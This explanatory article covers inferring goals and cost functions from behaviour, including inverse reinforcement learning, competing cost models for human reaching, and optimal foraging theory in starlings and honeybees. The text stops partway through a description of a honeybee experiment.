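# Inferring goals from behaviour: what the study of movement and animal foraging has learned about cost functions

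## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Inferring a goal from behaviour means watching what a person or an animal does, assuming that the behaviour is the best or nearly the best way to achieve something, and working out what that something is. Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour fits their surroundings, have used this method since the 1960s to ask what a foraging animal maximises when it takes one food and passes over another. Neuroscientists have used it since the 1980s to ask what people minimise when they move. Economists apply it to people who buy cars, and computer scientists began using it around 2000.

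The question arises because a body can do the same task in many ways. A hand can reach a cup along infinitely many paths, and on each path it can speed up and slow down in infinitely many ways. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of the hand, but the joints from shoulder to wrist allow seven independent rotations, so the elbow can swing up or down while the hand stays where it is. Opposing muscles pull on each joint, and a person can hold the same angle with both slack or both tense. Physiologists call this redundancy. The Russian neurophysiologist Nikolai Bernstein saw it as the basic difficulty of coordinating movement, since the task does not determine which way to move.

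Yet people reach for cups in much the same way, with small variations from one reach to the next. The nervous system may have a preference among the movements that would get the cup, selecting those that minimise some quantity, such as effort or the risk of a spill. Habit or the mechanics of the arm could also produce regular movements without minimising anything. Researchers who look for a goal start by assuming a preference, partly because they can write it down as a formula and test it.

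### Forward and inverse problems

A cost function is a formula that gives each possible behaviour a number, with lower numbers being better for the agent, meaning whoever or whatever does the choosing. When the sign is reversed so that higher numbers are better, computer scientists call it a reward function. Behavioural ecologists use the term currency for the quantity they assume an animal maximises, such as energy gained per minute.

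Let X be the set of behaviours open to an agent, and let J(x) be the cost of behaviour x. The forward problem is to find x*, the behaviour in X with the lowest cost, when J is known. The inverse problem is to work out the cost function J from X and x*.

Suppose a woman walks every morning from one corner of a rectangular lawn to the opposite corner. The lawn measures 40 metres by 30, so the route across the grass is 50 metres and the path round the edge is 70. These are her only two routes. Each metre adds 1 unit to her cost, and each metre on wet grass adds a further w, so the total is 50 + 50w for crossing and 70 for going round. The forward problem, finding her best route when w is known, is easy. If w is 0.1, the cost of crossing is 55 and she should cross, but if w is 1, it is 100 and she should go round.

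Suppose an observer sees her go round but does not know w. If the formula is right, 50 + 50w must be more than 70, so w must be more than 0.4. This gives the observer only a lower bound on her dislike of wet grass, since a w of 0.5 and a w of 500 would both fit what she does.

### The three parts of an optimality model

The observer had to assume a good deal to get even that far. Every optimality model has three parts: the agent's options, the quantity it maximises or minimises, and the limits on its choice, usually called constraints. In the walker's case, the options are two routes, the quantity is distance plus displeasure, and the only constraint so far is the layout of the lawn. In a model of reaching, the options might be all the possible time courses of the commands to the muscles, and the quantity might be the squared force that the muscles produce. The constraints would include the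 weight of the arm and the random error in muscle output. A bird that feeds on berries might choose how long to stay in each bush to maximise its energy gain per minute, constrained by how fast it can fly and swallow. Constraints also include limits on what an agent can sense, know or compute.

Suppose the woman doesn't mind wet grass but avoids the lawn because a sign tells people to keep off. The modeller can then replace the 50w term with a single penalty K for breaking the rule, and the same walk implies that K > 20. Or suppose the lawn has a low wire fence that the observer can't see from the window. Crossing was then never an option for her, so her route gives no information about w. The same is true if the fence is gone but she believes it is still there. The observer sees the same walk in all these cases, but a dislike of wet feet and respect for the rule belong in the cost function,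 while the fence and the mistaken belief belong among the constraints.

Even that sorting is partly the modeller's choice. The modeller can treat a rule against crossing the lawn as a penalty, which the woman would accept if a child fell over in the middle, or as a ban, which removes the crossing from her options. Both versions predict the same walk on ordinary mornings.

Different explanations of the same behaviour can predict different things when conditions change. In a dry August, the woman who goes round because she dislikes wet grass will cut across, while the woman who obeys the sign will still go round. This is the main reason for inferring a cost function, even though a record of habits is much easier to obtain. The record "she goes round" predicts well only while conditions stay the same. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give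 an example from economics. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past sales are a poor guide to what Danes would do under a lower one. A team of economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how they would behave under other rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such calculations depend on attributing behaviour to the right cause. If a fence kept the woman off the grass, an observer who thought she disliked wet grass would wrongly predict that she would cut across in August.

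Inferring a goal from behaviour does not require the agent to calculate anything. In the university lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what people optimise when they ride a bicycle. Most riders could not answer, yet they ride well. A modeller who fits a cost function to cycling claims that the rider moves as if minimising that cost, but makes no claim about whether practice, natural selection or something else led the rider to move that way.

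### Choices that unfold over time

The walker chose once, between two routes. Most behaviour is a run of choices in which each one alters what is possible next, and chance plays a part. A bee that flies to a distant flower arrives later and with less fuel, and may find the flower empty. The standard mathematical description of such a situation is the Markov decision process, which has five ingredients:

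- the states in which the agent can find itself (for the bee, where it is and how much nectar it carries);
- the actions open to it in each state, such as flying to the next flower or going home;
- the probabilities p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With β at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

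"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the past matters because the bee remembers which flowers it has emptied, the modeller has to include that memory in the state.

A rule that assigns an action to every state is a policy. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, and the mathematician Richard Bellman found a compact way to characterise it. Let V(s) be the total that an agent can expect from state s onwards if it always acts for the best. Then

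V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. A forager that follows this equation will sometimes pass over a good flower, because taking it would leave the forager badly placed for the next ten.

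Here the actions are the optimality model's options, the rewards and the discount factor make up the quantity to maximise, and the states and probabilities carry most of the constraints. Beliefs enter through the probabilities, because an agent acts on what it believes the chances to be. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true chances. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They also describe a study of professional tennis players that inferred beliefs instead of goals. A server's reward is hardly in doubt, at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the researchers could treat it as known and work out from the directions of the serves what the players believed about their chances. Choices depend on both goals and beliefs, so an observer generally has to know or assume something about one to infer the other.

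Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer program solves the forward problem through trial and error. It works well where the reward is obvious, as in chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies when someone else is acting and the reward is unknown. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so the researcher does not have to specify a reward function by hand. The inputs are usually a description of the states, actions and probabilities, and a record of what the agent did, and the output is the reward function r.

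In practice researchers seldom search through every conceivable r. They write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, and only the weights are unknown. For the bee this might be

r = w₁ × nectar − w₂ × flight time − w₃ × risk.

That makes the problem manageable but also fixes part of the answer in advance. If the bee cares about the temperature of the nectar and the formula has no term for it, the procedure will account for the effect as well as possible by adjusting the formula's three weights.

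Real behaviour also varies more than the theory allows. A Markov decision process normally has a single best action in each state, but a bee in what looks like the same state may go left one day and right the next. Rawat and Rust describe two ways to handle this. Economists assume that the agent knows something the observer does not, and that each choice was the best one given the full facts. Some versions of IRL treat the variation as error by an agent that sometimes fails to do what is best for it. From the same record, these two assumptions can lead to different estimates of what the agent wants.

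### Where inverse reinforcement learning came from

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, poses the problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising. The inputs are measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what its senses take in, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body. Including the body matters for animals and for human movement, because much of what looks like preference may be due to anatomy.

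Animals were part of the project from the start, and Russell cited work on how bees forage, how songbirds learn to sing, and why horses change gait. Of the two papers on horses, Hoyt and Taylor's title (1981) refers to the energetics of gait, and Farley and Taylor's (1991) to a mechanical trigger for the switch from trot to gallop. A horse that breaks into a gallop might be saving metabolic energy or limiting the forces on its legs, and an observer would see the same gallop either way. Russell also cited economists who had been inferring preferences from sequences of choices, so he knew that the problem had a history in another field.

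Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One of the two uses they named for the method was scientific, to ascertain the reward function "being optimized by a natural system". Researchers were already using reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn, and such a model needs a reward to run. For a living creature, that reward has to be determined from evidence, especially when it depends on several things at once. A foraging bee has to weigh nectar against flight time and risk, and nobody can work out by reasoning alone how many seconds of flight a drop of nectar is worth to it. Ng and Russell also found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that has occupied the field ever since.

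The other, practical use was to train machines for tasks whose reward an engineer cannot write down. The engineer records an expert at work, infers a reward from the recording, and trains a machine on it. The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust, is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. For that purpose the reward function only has to lead to good routes, and it hardly matters whether anyone can tell from its parameters what travellers care about. A biologist needs more, because the reward function is itself the finding. Good predictions are some evidence that a fitted reward is the agent's own, but a wrong reward can also predict well, as the example of the woman and her lawn showed.

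An AI system meant to learn what people want by watching them faces the same inverse problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell imagines a household robot that watches its owner get up, grind brown things in a noisy machine and do something with steam and milk. From this, he says, the robot should conclude that the owner values coffee in the morning.

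Scientists still infer goals from behaviour. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) presents a method for inferring the rewards of mice that lets the reward weights change from moment to moment, as one would expect when a thirsty mouse drinks its fill. The researchers tested it on simulated agents whose rewards they had set, then on mice in a maze, and finally on freely moving mice. They recovered rewards only in the experiments with a limited number of separate states, because the calculation needs the value V of every state and becomes intractable when position and posture vary continuously. They could compare the inferred reward with the true one for the simulated agents, but a mouse's true reward is unknown, so confidence in that result has to come from other evidence.

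## What do reaching movements minimise?

For decades neuroscientists have used reaching, one of the simplest arm movements, to test ideas about what the nervous system minimises. In a typical experiment a person sits at a table and moves one hand across it from a starting point to a target, while a machine records the hand's position hundreds of times a second. The hand travels in a nearly straight line, and its speed plotted against time forms a bell-shaped curve that peaks about halfway through the movement.

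Anatomy alone does not explain why the hand moves straight, because turning either the shoulder or the elbow on its own carries the hand along an arc. To move it straight, a person has to combine the two rotations in proportions that change during the reach. *Formation and Control of Optimal Trajectory in Human Multijoint Arm Movement* (Uno, Kawato and Suzuki, 1989) describes measurements that Morasso published in 1981. The hand's path and speed curve were much the same wherever on the table people moved, although the joint angles followed widely different courses in different places. A cost function for reaching has to reproduce this consistency in the hand's movement.

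### Smoothness of the hand's path

In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that people make the smoothest movement that will bring the hand to the target in a given time. They measured roughness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which a bus passenger feels when the driver stamps on the brake. If x and y are the hand's coordinates on the table and the movement lasts T seconds, the cost is

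J = ½ ∫₀ᵀ [ (d³x/dt³)² + (d³y/dt³)² ] dt.

Flash and Hogan assumed that the hand starts and finishes at rest, with zero acceleration at both ends. The calculus of variations, which finds the best curve where ordinary calculus finds the best number, then requires the sixth derivative of x to be zero. That makes x a polynomial of the fifth degree, and the position, velocity and acceleration at the two ends determine its six coefficients. With s = t/T as the fraction of the time that has passed, running from 0 to 1, the solution is

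x(s) = x₀ + (x_f − x₀)(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵),

where x₀ is the starting position and x_f the final one. The solution for y has the same bracket. At every moment the hand has covered the same fraction of its sideways distance as of its forward distance, so the path is a straight line.

Differentiating gives the speed. For a reach of length D it is

v(s) = (D/T) × 30s²(1 − s)².

This curve is a symmetrical bell that peaks at s = ½, where its value is 30 × ¼ × ¼ = 1.875. The mean speed is D/T, so the top speed should be 1.875 times the mean for any distance and duration. A 30-centimetre reach that takes 0.65 seconds has a mean speed of 46 centimetres per second and should peak at about 87.

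Some plausible costs don't produce a bell-shaped speed curve. If people minimised squared force when moving a simple weight along a line, speed as a multiple of its mean would follow a parabola, 6s(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the movement time elapsed. Its peak would be only 1.5 times the mean. The force would also have to jump from zero to its maximum at the start, whereas people's reaches begin gently.

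Uno and colleagues report that minimum jerk closely matched the recordings for targets in front of the body. It also matched reaches in which the hand had to pass through a third point on the way. But the model cannot predict how long a reach should take. The lowest possible jerk cost is proportional to D²/T⁵, where D is the distance and T is the duration, so doubling the duration divides the cost by 32. Because a longer duration always lowers the cost, the modeller has to supply the duration.

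### Smoothness of the joint torques

Minimum jerk makes the same prediction for a long arm and a short one, and for an empty hand and a hand holding a brick. Uno and colleagues found this very strange, and argued that the cost ought to depend on the mechanics of the thing being moved. They proposed that people minimise changes in torque, the turning force at a joint:

J = ½ ∫₀ᵀ Σᵢ (dτᵢ/dt)² dt,

where τᵢ is the torque at joint i.

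For a single weight moving along a line, minimising the rate of change of force is the same as minimising jerk, because force is mass times acceleration and its rate of change is mass times jerk. The two costs differ in a real arm, where a moving forearm pulls on the upper arm with a force that depends on posture and speed. These interactions also make the problem too hard to solve with a formula, so Uno and colleagues used a computer to improve the movement step by step, for a simulated arm with a 25-centimetre upper arm and a 35-centimetre forearm.

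For reaches in front of the body, minimum torque change and minimum jerk predict nearly the same movement, a roughly straight path with a bell-shaped speed curve. Uno and colleagues therefore tested reaches for which the predictions differed. One began with the arm stretched out to the side and ended in front of the body. Minimum jerk predicts a straight path wherever a reach starts and ends, while minimum torque change predicts a gentle outward curve for this one, and the seven people tested moved along curves. Uno and colleagues also asked people to pass through a point on one side of the direct line, and then through its mirror image on the other side. By symmetry, minimum jerk predicts mirror-image paths with identical speed curves. Minimum torque change does not, because the arm is not symmetrical about the line, and Uno and colleagues concluded that the recordings supported their torque-change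 model.

The curved paths are good evidence against a cost that depends only on the hand's motion. They are weaker evidence for torque change in particular, since other costs that depend on the arm's mechanics could also produce curved paths.

### Accuracy with noisy muscles

Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert objected in 1998 that nobody had explained why a nervous system should have evolved to minimise jerk or torque change, except that doing so produces smooth movements. It was also unclear how the brain could estimate such a quantity and add it up over a whole reach. They started instead from signal-dependent noise, the random error in a muscle's action that grows with the strength of the command. The firing of the neurons that drive muscles fluctuates more as the firing rate rises, with a standard deviation of some 10 to 25 per cent of the mean.

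Harris and Wolpert proposed that people choose the commands that make the final position of the hand or eye vary as little as possible from one attempt to the next. Suppose that a movement consists of a series of commands uₜ, one for each small step of time, and that each unit of command at step t shifts the final position by pₜ. In a simple linear system, the average final position is Σ pₜuₜ and its variance is

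V = k Σ pₜ²uₜ²,

where k sets the strength of the noise. The best commands are those with the lowest V among all that reach the target on average.

Because the commands are squared, spreading them out reduces the variance. If two moments have equal effect on the final position, with p equal to 1 for both, a single command of 10 gives a variance of 100k, while two commands of 5 give 25k each, or 50k in all. Sudden changes in movement need large commands, so the most accurate movement is also a smooth one. The squaring also means that a movement chosen for accuracy looks much like one chosen to save effort. If the noise were the same for weak and strong commands, the best plan would be to move as violently as possible, to leave less time for errors to build up.

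The minimum-variance theory also covered saccades, the jumps our eyes make when we look from one thing to another. Engineers had suggested that saccades take the least possible time, which would require full force in one direction and then full force in the other. Harris and Wolpert simulated a 10-degree saccade lasting 50 milliseconds under both theories. Both brought the eye to the target on time, but the full-force version gave a lopsided speed curve and a larger spread of final positions. Minimum variance gave the symmetrical curve that real eyes produce. It also reproduced the slow finish of saccades larger than about 30 degrees, and the way their top speed levels off. Others had explained the levelling off by an upper limit on the command, but Harris and Wolpert reproduced it without assuming one.

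For arm movements, the theory accounts for a trade-off that every dart player knows. According to Fitts's law, a long-established regularity, the time people take to hit a target is

T = a + b log₂(2A/W),

where A is the distance, W is the width of the target, and a and b are constants that the experimenter measures. Halving the width adds the same time as doubling the distance. Under signal-dependent noise, a narrow target calls for a small spread of final positions, which calls for weak commands, which take longer to move the hand. Harris and Wolpert computed the shortest movement that would land on a target 95 per cent of the time, and Fitts's law emerged.

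Harris and Wolpert's simulated reaches also had bell-shaped speed curves, which hardly changed when the arm's inertia was halved or doubled. The same principle reproduced the way people slow down at the tight ends when drawing an ellipse. Harris and Wolpert did no new experiments, but compared their simulations with recordings that others had already published. The theory was persuasive because one assumption about noise accounted for several regularities that had previously needed separate explanations. It also explained smoothness as a way to be accurate, and people can learn about accuracy by noticing when they miss.

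### Correcting only the errors that matter

All three theories specify the best trajectory before the movement starts. But people do not repeat a trajectory exactly, and they adjust a movement while making it. Todorov (2004) describes how researchers moved from optimising a planned trajectory to optimising a feedback law, a rule that sets the next muscle command from the body's estimated state. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, proposed that people's movements come close to following the best such law, given noisy muscles and delayed, noisy senses.

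Suppose a woman has to bring her two index fingertips together anywhere in front of her. If both hands drift 2 centimetres to the right, the fingertips will still meet, so she doesn't need to correct anything. If only the left hand drifts, so that the fingertips would miss by 2 centimetres, she has to close the gap. If effort grows with the square of the correction, moving one hand the whole 2 centimetres takes 4 units of effort, while moving each hand 1 centimetre takes 1 + 1 = 2. The best response is therefore to move both hands, even though only one drifted.

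In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan state the general rule that an optimal controller corrects deviations from the average movement only when they interfere with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort, and the corrective command adds noise, which may create an error that does matter. They define a harmless, or redundant, deviation as one that doesn't change the expected cost of the rest of the movement, which is the value V of the previous section with its sign reversed. They show that for a broad class of systems the optimal controller leaves redundant deviations alone and resists deviations that lead to states with a higher expected cost.

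In simulations of a task like the one with the fingertips, the two hands always stopped close together, but where they met varied considerably between attempts. A controller designed to follow a planned path would have suppressed variation in both the distance between the hands and the meeting place. The theory can therefore draw on evidence from the variation between attempts, which the average path does not show.

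Todorov and Jordan looked for that evidence in people moving a hand through a series of targets. With few targets, the hand's position should vary little at each target and more in between, where its exact position doesn't affect success. With many targets close together, or a continuous line to trace, position matters along more of the path, so the variation should be more even. In one experiment, eight people either moved through six targets or traced smooth curves. Todorov and Jordan measured unevenness as the difference between the largest and smallest variance along the path, divided by the mean variance. This index was 2.10 for the targets and 1.43 for the curves, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, people moved through either 5 or 21 targets, and Todorov and Jordan simulated controllers that tracked people's average paths. The controllers reproduced the averages but not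 the change in the pattern of variation between 5 and 21 targets.

Optimal feedback control still needs a cost, and the theory does not supply one. Mistry, Theodorou and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal control of reaching includes kinematic constraints*, set out the usual choice for a reach. In slightly simplified form it is

J = w_p|p − p*|² + w_v|v|² + w_f|f|² + r Σ|uₜ|².

The first three terms penalise distance from the target p*, velocity, and force at the end of the movement. The last term adds up the squared commands over the whole movement and represents effort. No term specifies the path, yet with suitable weights the best reaches look like minimum-jerk movements.

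The main weakness is the choice of weights. Todorov and Jordan note that if the weight r is too large, the best strategy is not to move at all. They chose a value low enough to avoid unrealistic undershooting but high enough to have some effect, 0.002 in most simulations and 0.00002 for a heavier arm working against gravity. Nobody had measured r in a person. The costs are squared partly for convenience, because this makes the optimal control law easy to compute. Todorov concedes in a later technical paper that the criteria that matter to behaviour are unlikely to be quadratic everywhere.

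The usual cost may also be missing a term. Mistry and colleagues had 16 people reach while holding a robotic handle that pushed the hand to the right as it sped up and back to the left as it slowed down. Letting the handle carry them off course and back would have taken less effort, but with practice people returned towards their original straight paths. To reproduce this, Mistry and colleagues had to add a penalty for sideways movement, which they suggest protects against errors in a person's knowledge of the forces. Feedback control can easily include such a penalty because it works with almost any cost, but this also means that simulating a reach successfully is weak evidence that the chosen cost is right.

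### The energy cost of changing force

Effort in these models is a squared command, which no instrument can measure directly. Metabolic energy, the fuel a body burns, is measurable, and saving it has an obvious benefit. But minimising energy seemed to predict the wrong movements. Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021) point out in *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements* that cost functions based on mechanical work or squared muscle force give speed curves that are jagged or not bell-shaped. They thought the accounts of energy use were incomplete.

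To switch a muscle on, the body releases calcium inside its fibres, and to switch it off the body has to pump the calcium back, which takes energy. Force builds up more slowly than activation does, so producing a given force in a short burst takes more activation and more calcium. Wong and colleagues therefore wrote the energy used in a movement as

E = c_W W + c_F Ḟ,

where W is the mechanical work, Ḟ is the peak rate at which muscle force changes, and c_W and c_F convert the two into metabolic energy.

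To test the second term, Wong and colleagues had to vary it while holding the first constant. Ten people swung both arms from side to side in time with a metronome, while a robotic frame supported the arms against gravity. For a regular swing of size A repeated f times a second, torque is proportional to Af² and speed to Af, so mechanical power is proportional to their product, A²f³. Power stays constant if A shrinks in proportion to f^(−3/2), so they reduced the swing from 12.5 degrees at the lowest frequency to 3.5 degrees at the highest. The rate of change of force, proportional to Af³, then grows as f^(3/2). With f swings per second, the cost of changing force should grow as f^(5/2) per second.

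The researchers measured people's energy use from the gases they breathed out, and subtracted the energy they used when sitting still. As the frequency rose 2.33-fold, from 0.58 to 1.36 swings a second, net metabolic power rose 3.56-fold, from 5.32 to 18.95 watts. The higher figure is slightly less than the extra power a person needs to stand instead of sit. Mechanical power barely changed, so work could not explain the rise. The known inefficiency of fast-moving muscles could not explain it either, because the hands moved more slowly at the higher frequencies. A standard computer model of muscle predicted a rise of only 1.42-fold.

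The formula with a constant cost of work and a force cost growing as f^(5/2) fitted the averages well but explained only half of the variation in individual measurements. With the same coefficients, it also predicted reasonably well the energy use of a second group of ten people, two of whom had been in the first group. Wong and colleagues measured energy use for the whole body and estimated force from joint torque. They acknowledge that some process other than calcium pumping may have contributed to the extra energy use.

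They then applied the fitted cost to ordinary reaching. For a 30-centimetre reach lasting 0.65 seconds, the movement that used the least energy had a bell-shaped speed curve, which correlated 0.99 with the human one. The correlation was 0.98 for minimising torque change and 0.82 for minimising squared muscle activation. When they let the duration vary and added a penalty for time, the predicted duration increased with distance roughly as it does in people. They set the penalty to match people's average speed, so only the pattern across distances is a prediction.

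The figure of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because two smooth humps over the same interval will usually correlate highly, whatever produced them. Even the parabola that minimises squared force, which starts and stops abruptly, correlates 0.98 with the minimum-jerk curve. The simulation also required the hand's acceleration to be zero at both ends, which alone rules out an abrupt start. The energy measurements are better evidence that jerky movement matters, because Wong and colleagues showed that it uses a lot of energy without relying on the shape of a reach.

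### One curve, four costs

Wong and colleagues say that their study does not distinguish minimising energy from minimising variance, because both predict similar reaches. They think both may matter, with variance dominating in fast, accurate movements and energy in slower ones. A weighted mixture of the two would also fit the bell-shaped curve.

The four costs predict similar speed curves because all of them favour a gentle start and a gentle stop. The costs based on jerk, torque change and energy penalise rapid changes in force or acceleration. The variance cost penalises large commands, and because muscles respond slowly, changing force quickly takes a large command. With distance and duration also fixed, the curves can differ little. Minimising squared force on a simple weight does not produce a bell-shaped curve, so the bell shape rules out some costs, but it cannot distinguish between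 these four.

Brain recordings have not yet settled which cost reaching movements minimise. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) concludes that optimisation models reproduce the paths people take but cannot predict how populations of neurons produce the movement. *Optimality Principles in Human Point-to-Manifold Reaching Accounting for Muscle Dynamics* (Wochner, Driess and colleagues, 2020) instead uses data from a task in which people pointed at a vertical bar and could touch it at any height. Different costs predict different final hand positions in this task, whereas a single target fixes where the hand finishes under all of them.

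## What do foraging animals maximise?

Researchers who study reaching don't know in advance what the hand should minimise. Ecologists who study foraging have a better starting point, because natural selection favours fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an animal leaves. If selection has shaped how animals feed, they should feed in ways that keep fitness high. But nobody can count the descendants a bird gains or loses by staying ten seconds longer in a bush. Ecologists therefore need a substitute for fitness, called a currency, that they can measure over a short period. Since 1966, most have used energy.

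In 1966 the *American Naturalist* printed two papers back to back, by Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka and by J. M. Emlen, which explained animals' diets by the time and energy needed to obtain each food and the energy it provides. Gathering energy faster lets a parent feed more young, and it leaves an animal that needs only a fixed amount more time to rest, find a mate or watch for predators. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, write that researchers usually assume animals maximise their long-term rate of energy intake because doing so minimises the loss of other opportunities.

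Maximising energy gained per unit time leads to predictions that are not obvious. Suppose a bird eats large insects, which yield 10 joules and take 5 seconds to handle, and small ones, which yield 3 joules and take 3 seconds. If it finds a large insect after every 3 seconds of searching and eats only those, it gets 10 joules every 8 seconds, or 1.25 joules a second. A small insect yields only 1 joule per second of handling, so the bird should ignore small insects however many there are. If it finds a large insect only after every 15 seconds of searching, eating only large ones yields 0.5 joules a second, so it should eat small ones too. Diets should therefore narrow when good food is plentiful and widen when it is scarce. In a 1988 retrospective in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Pianka called this result exceedingly robust.

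### When to leave a patch

Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) addresses how long a forager should stay in one place when its food is running out. The theorem has since been applied to much more than feeding. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues, 2013) lists uses that include how long animals copulate and how long a virus multiplies inside a bacterium before bursting it.

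Let g(t) be the energy that a bird has gained after t seconds in a berry bush, and let T be the flying time between bushes, which are all alike. One round of flying and feeding takes t + T seconds, so the bird's average rate is

R(t) = g(t)/(t + T).

At the best t, the slope of R is zero:

R′(t) = [g′(t)(t + T) − g(t)]/(t + T)² = 0,

which gives

g′(t) = g(t)/(t + T).

The left side is the bush's current rate of yield, and the right side is the average rate over the whole round, including the flight. Staying raises the average while the bush's rate is above it and lowers the average once the rate falls below it, so the bird should leave when the two are equal. Leaving then maximises the average only if the bush's rate falls as the bird feeds, as it does when the bird eats the easy berries first.

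Suppose g(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) joules, so that the bush holds 100 joules and yields 10 a second at first. The condition becomes

T = 10(e^(t/10) − 1) − t.

If the flight between bushes takes 7.2 seconds, the bird should stay at each bush for 10 seconds. It then takes 63 joules from each bush and leaves when the yield has dropped to 3.7 joules a second, which is also its average rate, including flight time. If the flight takes 19.8 seconds, the bird should stay for 15 seconds and take 78 joules, and its average falls to 2.2 joules a second. Missing the best time by a few seconds makes little difference, however. With the short flight, a bird that stays for 15 seconds instead of 10 still gains 3.5 joules a second, only 5 per cent less than the maximum.

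Although patches in nature differ, the same rule applies to all of them: the bird should leave a bush when the bush's yield falls to the average for the habitat, and skip any bush that starts below that average. To apply the rule, a modeller must know the average, which depends on when the bird leaves. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (2026) gets round this by assuming a value for the average, working out the leaving times it implies, and simulating the reward and time a forager would accumulate.

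The theorem also implies that how long the bird should stay in a bush depends on how rich the bush is relative to the others. If every bush held 200 joules instead of 100, with the same curve otherwise, both sides of the equation would double and the bird should still stay for 10 seconds. If only one rare bush held 200 joules, the bird should stay there for 17 seconds, because the average elsewhere would hardly have changed. Calcagno and colleagues point out that experimenters have often tested the theorem on the mistaken assumption that better patches always call for longer stays.

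Accounting for energy use doesn't necessarily change the answer either. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2018) subtracts energy at the same constant rate during feeding and travel. This term appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, so the bird should still leave at the same moment. The best leaving time changes when the activities use energy at different rates. If flying uses 1 joule per second more than feeding, the best stay after a 7.2-second flight rises from 10 seconds to about 11.

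The theorem assumes that the forager knows how good the patches are and meets a fresh one each time. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* (2025), which applies the theorem to shoppers, lists such knowledge among its formal assumptions. Experiments with few patches violate the assumption that each patch is fresh. In *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* (2026), researchers gave pigeons two platforms with 30 baited holes each, and varied the effort of travel by raising one or both platforms 75 centimetres off the ground. A pigeon that left one platform could only go to the other, so the value of leaving depended on how much it had already eaten there.

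### Starlings and the length of the journey

Alejandro Kacelnik tested the theorem on wild starlings in a field experiment published in 1984. *Starlings exploiting patches* (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990) describes how he trained parent birds to collect mealworms for their young from a dispenser that made them wait longer for each successive worm. He varied the travel time by moving the dispenser closer to the nest or farther away. When the journey was longer, the birds took more worms per visit, and the average number was close to the one that would maximise their rate. Cuthill found the same in a laboratory, where starlings flew back and forth between two perches to simulate travel and had to hop more times for each successive helping of crumbs.

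The number of worms is stronger evidence for the theorem than the increase in load with distance. In a later experiment, Cuthill and Kacelnik, in *Central place foraging*, gave wild parent starlings feeders that supplied food at a constant rate. Without diminishing returns, the birds no longer had the usual reason to take more on a longer journey, but they still carried larger loads from farther away. Something else can therefore produce the increase, so the increase alone is little evidence for the theorem.

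Cuthill and colleagues then made the journeys unpredictable. Before each visit to the feeder, a starling had to make either 5 flights or 60, with equal probability. A bird that maximises its rate should ignore the journey it has just made, because it doesn't affect the next one. In the berry example, if flights of 7.2 and 19.8 seconds came at random, the bird should stay for about 13 seconds after either. But the six starlings consistently took more food after a long journey than after a short one, and earlier journeys had no effect.

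A full crop (the pouch in which a bird holds food) could not explain this. Six other starlings, given a reward for every five hops from a feeder that stopped after the fifth reward, took equal numbers of rewards after long and short journeys. Cuthill and colleagues kept the assumption that the birds maximise their rate of food intake, and looked for constraints that might keep them from the best policy. They also showed that responding to the latest journey is the right policy where journey times change over time and tend to stay long or short for a while.

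### Energy per second or energy per joule

In the starling experiments, time was assumed to be the scarce resource, but an animal may instead have to limit the energy it spends. Ecologists define the net rate as energy gained minus energy spent, all divided by time, and efficiency as energy gained divided by energy spent. Some define efficiency as the net gain divided by energy spent, which is exactly 1 lower and ranks the options in the same order.

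| | Gained (joules) | Spent (joules) | Time (seconds) | Net rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Option B | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 10 |

An animal that maximises net rate should choose A, and one that maximises efficiency should choose B.

The best-known evidence for efficiency comes from honeybees. A honeybee carries nectar home in her crop, and often leaves a good source before the crop is full. The simple form of the marginal value theorem can't explain why she leaves if the flowers are not running out. In *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985) suspected that she leaves because of the nectar's weight, since each milligram increases the energy she uses in flight by about 1 per cent.

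Experimenters trained 12 marked bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. Each flower held a microlitre of sugar solution containing about 10 joules of energy, and the experimenters refilled it after every visit. They used a sliding cover to control how long a bee had to fly before she could land on the next flower, from about 4 seconds for one bee to 50 for another. A bee needed roughly 55 flower visits to fill her crop.

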